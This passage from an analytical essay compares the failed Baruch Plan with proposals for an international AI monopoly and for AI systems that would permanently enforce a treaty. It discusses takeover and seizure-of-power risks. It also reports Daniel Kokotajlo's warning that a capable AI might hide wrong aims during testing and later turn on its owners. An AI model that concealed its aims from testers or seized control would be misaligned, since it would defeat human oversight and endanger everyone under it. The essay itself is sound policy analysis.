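- The American armed forces wanted atomic bombs to defend Europe, and many officials expected their monopoly to last for years.
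- By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* support this view. They show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable.

The veto mattered less than the public argument suggested. Time reported that delegates privately called Baruch's clause "unrealistic". Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. Baruch's outline gave the authority plants and inspectors but no army. Even if Stalin had agreed, the regime's permanence would have depended on whether the American government of the day was willing to fight over a seized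 reactor.

### From the singleton to a single AI project

Only a much stronger body could have removed that dependence. Bostrom calls such a body a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI, so it is not good or bad by definition.

Modern proposals for an AI monopoly stop well short of this. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international laboratory that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.) Members would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the same limit Scher and colleagues chose. Cloud computing companies would enforce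 the ban at first, and members would later track chips and restrict exports.

The laboratory would first try to build provably safe systems about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable systems. Otherwise it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023) describes the same consortium as the world's only AGI project, which would put the technology under democratic oversight.

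Unlike a simple ban, the consortium would share its scientific results with its members, perhaps including new medicines, and give small countries some say over a technology they could never have built alone. In the model used above for the INF Treaty, these benefits would give each government another reason to stay.

Hausenloy and colleagues don't discuss whether governments would agree to any of this. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. But Soviet spies penetrated the project, so it is better evidence that a large project can't.

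Some more recent writers prefer to avoid a monopoly. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post on the Baruch Plan, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible. Governments did this with atomic energy when they set up the much weaker IAEA in 1957. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that let outsiders tell military AI from civilian AI. Governments would accept a cartel more easily than a single laboratory, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

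### How AI could keep a regime going

An international laboratory would still have human directors and member governments that could change their minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI could remove this weakness and let an institution pursue almost any aim for millions of years. One of their examples is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

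1. The founders store the institution's aims in AI systems as well as in a written text. A text cannot settle every case its drafters failed to foresee, but a stored AI could judge new cases as they arise.
2. The institution keeps copies in many places and uses error correction to repair any that become corrupted.
3. AI systems do the work of officials, inspectors and soldiers. They don't age or die, so no successor with different aims takes over.
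4. Working systems have to learn, and learning might change their aims. The institution therefore tests them, resets them often and restarts the original AI to check their decisions.
5. The institution has overwhelming military and economic power, and uses it to stop anyone from building a rival.

*The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of a paper by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares the fourth step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

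Error correction can greatly reduce the risk of corruption. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption each year, and once a year the institution restores every copy to the version that the majority share. A single copy would have a 63 per cent chance of corruption within a century. With three copies, the risk over a century falls to about 3 per cent, because at least two would have to be corrupted in the same year. With eleven, the risk is about 0.04 per cent over a million years.

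However, copying protects only what the founders put into the original. If a shared flaw has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of affecting all the copies at once, the chance of failure over a century is about 10 per cent, no matter how many copies there are.

The argument about succession also has limits. Finnveden and colleagues mention the economist Bryan Caplan's claim that changes of leader were the main source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's finding that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than ageing, so the institution would depend heavily on its control of force.

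That control might be affordable. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, so watching one person constantly would have cost about $88,000 a year. Computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, which would cut the annual cost to between $300 and $15,000 after ten years. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that an institution would need to watch everyone so closely.

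They claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build it. They are more confident that it could store its aims and defeat rivals than that it could give AI the right aims and prevent drift. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that there will be the kind of sudden AI takeover that could put one power in charge. He adds that any such power would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, though a regime restraining AI would hardly need to last that long.

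The institution could start out stable enough to last only a few decades and use that time to invest in greater stability. Its failure rate would then fall with age because the institution itself was getting stronger, not just because weaker ones had already failed.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

AI could also help to enforce a treaty while leaving governments in charge. Members could require the AI agents that run their data centres and do their research to refuse any task the treaty forbids, and let one another inspect how they trained those agents. A leader who wanted to cheat would then need people, or other AI systems, to do the work. If the treaty-bound agents did nine-tenths of a country's AI research, a secret project would have to rely on the people and systems that did the other tenth.

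Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise between them and give those systems the power to enforce it. Each side could then rely on these systems instead of the other's promises.

AI agents that only refuse forbidden tasks would not make a regime permanent, because a government could withdraw from the treaty and retrain them. But they would make secret cheating harder, so a determined government would be more likely to leave openly, which would at least warn the other members.

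### Trusting the enforcer

The most obvious difficulty is that an AI commanding the world's inspectors and weapons has to be trustworthy, but the regime exists to buy time to learn how to build trustworthy AI. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo explains that testing may not show whether an AI is trustworthy, because a capable AI with the wrong aims might realise that they were wrong and conceal them until it no longer had to. If governments put such a system in charge of enforcement, they could cause the catastrophe they were trying to prevent.

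Finnveden and colleagues reply that an enforcer would be easier to align than a superintelligence, because it would need only roughly human ability. The institution would suppress unsafe systems, so the enforcer would not have to compete with them, and its makers could use slow and expensive methods. It could also handle some borderline cases differently than its makers would, as long as it stopped all flagrant violations and rarely interfered with anything else.

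This is a good reply if trustworthy human-level AI is much easier to build than safe superintelligence, because the enforcer might then be ready decades before the safe method. If the two are about equally hard, the safe method will arrive soon after the enforcer, and there will be little need for permanent restraint. In either case, an ordinary treaty has to last until the enforcer is ready. If the treaty fails at 3 per cent a year and a trustworthy enforcer arrives at 5 per cent a year, the bridge formula gives a 63 per cent chance that the treaty will last long enough.

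Weaker AI could help sooner by comparing chip records, electricity use and satellite images, and alerting human inspectors to anything suspicious. Members would not need to trust it much, because it could not act on its own alarms. They could also use several systems from different countries. If three systems each missed 20 per cent of violations independently, less than 1 per cent of violations would escape all three. But governments would still decide how to respond to an alarm, and because those political decisions would still set a minimum failure rate, weaker AI could make a regime last longer but not make it permanent.

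### The monopoly as a source of danger

A monopoly might build the dangerous system itself. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of about 10 per cent a year. Closing nine of them cuts the risk to 1 per cent a year, but the remaining developer would still have about a 63 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over a century.

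The laboratory would have to do some dangerous research because, like Baruch's authority, it would need to stay near the frontier to recognise violations. Even its safety work could be risky. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if methods for getting the same ability out of smaller models leaked, they could make the largest existing models much more powerful.

Their best answer is the rule that the laboratory stops if it cannot prove its systems safe. A monopoly could obey this rule even if that meant waiting for years, because it would have no competitors to fall behind. OpenAI paused some of its training for only weeks in 2026, while its competitors carried on.

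Someone would still have to judge the proof. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that the laboratory vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes the drawbacks of such secrecy on the blog Planned Obsolescence. When METR recently assessed the leading companies, it had to justify its questions in advance, and the companies could censor what it published. For months only a few METR staff could discuss all the evidence. The researcher argues that fully open research would let outsiders notice dangers that nobody had thought to ask about.

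A secret project could also read open research, so a reasonable compromise might be a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction, which Hausenloy and colleagues mention as an alternative. The laboratories could check one another's claims without publishing everything, though each additional laboratory could also leak secrets.

### Seizure of power

Whoever controlled the only advanced AI might be able to control much else. Kokotajlo points out that a president would find it hard to use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States, but superintelligence would be as useful in domestic politics as in war. He therefore opposes an AI monopoly or oligopoly. Plan A would let other companies and countries catch up, and each country would regulate its own companies while other countries checked that it was doing so.

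A seizure of power could also be permanent. Governments can rebuild a lapsed treaty, but a dictator who captured a self-entrenching regime would inherit all its defences. In the model of lapses and rebuilding, seizure would be another absorbing state alongside catastrophe, so the yearly chance of seizure would also have to keep falling.

Supporters can answer that the founders would limit and divide the enforcer's power. The founders could require several countries to approve any use of force, and publish how they trained the AI so that outsiders could look for hidden loyalties. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution might need to control only very destructive weapons, potential rivals and unauthorised space travel. Everyone else could still speak freely and vote.

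These limits would help, but a force that can stop the United States or China from building a superintelligence can also compel them to do other things. Letting each great power block the enforcer reduces the danger of tyranny, but it makes the regime depend again on what those governments want.

### Permanent mistakes

As Zaidi and Dafoe note, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed supplying national power plants with nuclear material that the authority had "denatured" so that nobody could use it in a bomb. This was a serious technical mistake, because such denaturing is impossible. A permanent enforcer of the report's rules could have gone on distributing dangerous material because its founders had classed it as safe.

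The founders of an AI regime could also make the opposite mistake and set the limit on AI too low, in which case people could lose medical advances for ever. Finnveden and colleagues say that an institution very afraid of drift might halt progress in philosophy or technology to avoid arguments that could change its aims. They also acknowledge that repeatedly testing and resetting AI systems could be a serious wrong if those systems can suffer.

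The natural remedy is to build in review, as Baruch's plan did by calling for constant re-examination of the line between dangerous and harmless work. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists any change not made through an approved procedure, such as a democratic vote. Its AI would protect the procedure for changing the rules rather than the rules themselves.

But a review that can correct a mistake can also end a good regime. Suppose a reckless proposal to lift the limits has a 10 per cent chance of winning a vote, and a justified one has an 80 per cent chance. If the votes were independent, requiring two of them ten years apart would cut the reckless proposal's chance to 1 per cent and the justified one's to 64 per cent. That is a good tradeoff, but the regime would still have some chance of ending at every review.

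### Getting rivals to agree

A permanent regime cannot begin unless rivals accept the transition to it. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concludes from the Baruch Plan that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity. A permanent regime would require them to give up more than the Baruch Plan would have, with no way to reverse the decision.

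In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not let a country safely destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or block all of them in flight. If so, no state could impose a monopoly on the United States, Russia or China without their consent. Finnveden and colleagues assume that their institution has uncontested military dominance, which it could not have until the nuclear powers gave up their weapons or put them under its control.

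Trying to gain such dominance could be dangerous even if achieving it was impossible. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns in the same volume that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. An international project that seemed to be under American control could provoke the attack its founders hoped to prevent.

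Supporters can still argue, as noted earlier, that a government afraid of losing control of superintelligence gives up little by not building it. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions, advanced AI would more likely than not turn on its owners. A leader who agreed would see much less to lose from restraint than Stalin did.

Negotiators could also avoid Baruch's mistake by having both sides make concessions at the same time, in small steps, with plants spread among the members as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed. With smaller steps, each side loses less if the other stops, but there are more points at which one of them could stop. With five stages and a 10 per cent chance of collapse at each, the transition would have a 59 per cent chance of success. With ten stages, the chance of collapse at each would have to fall to about 5 per cent to give the same chance of success.

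### The premises each side has to defend

The case for a permanent monopoly depends on two premises. The first is that every state able to resist the monopoly would consent to it. The second is that the monopoly's own chance of causing a disaster, by accident or through a seizure of power, would shrink quickly and keep shrinking. The events of 1946 count against the first premise, though leaders who feared their own AI might behave differently. There is no evidence for or against the second, because nobody has run such a monopoly.

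The case for permanent AI enforcement requires the same consent, and it also depends on people learning to build a trustworthy human-level AI long before they learn to build a safe superintelligence. For permanent enforcement to be desirable and not just possible, the founders would need a review procedure that allows good changes and blocks reckless ones, and they would have to get it nearly right before handing over control.

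Opponents of permanence must also defend the premise that an ordinary regime is likely to last until a safe method arrives. If a safe method is ten years away on average, a regime that fails at 3 per cent a year has a 77 per cent chance of lasting that long, and improving on that would not justify risking a permanent tyranny. If the safe method is a hundred years away on average, the chance is only 25 per cent. Opponents would then have to show that governments could quickly rebuild a failed regime, or that a lasting tyranny would be worse than the catastrophe.
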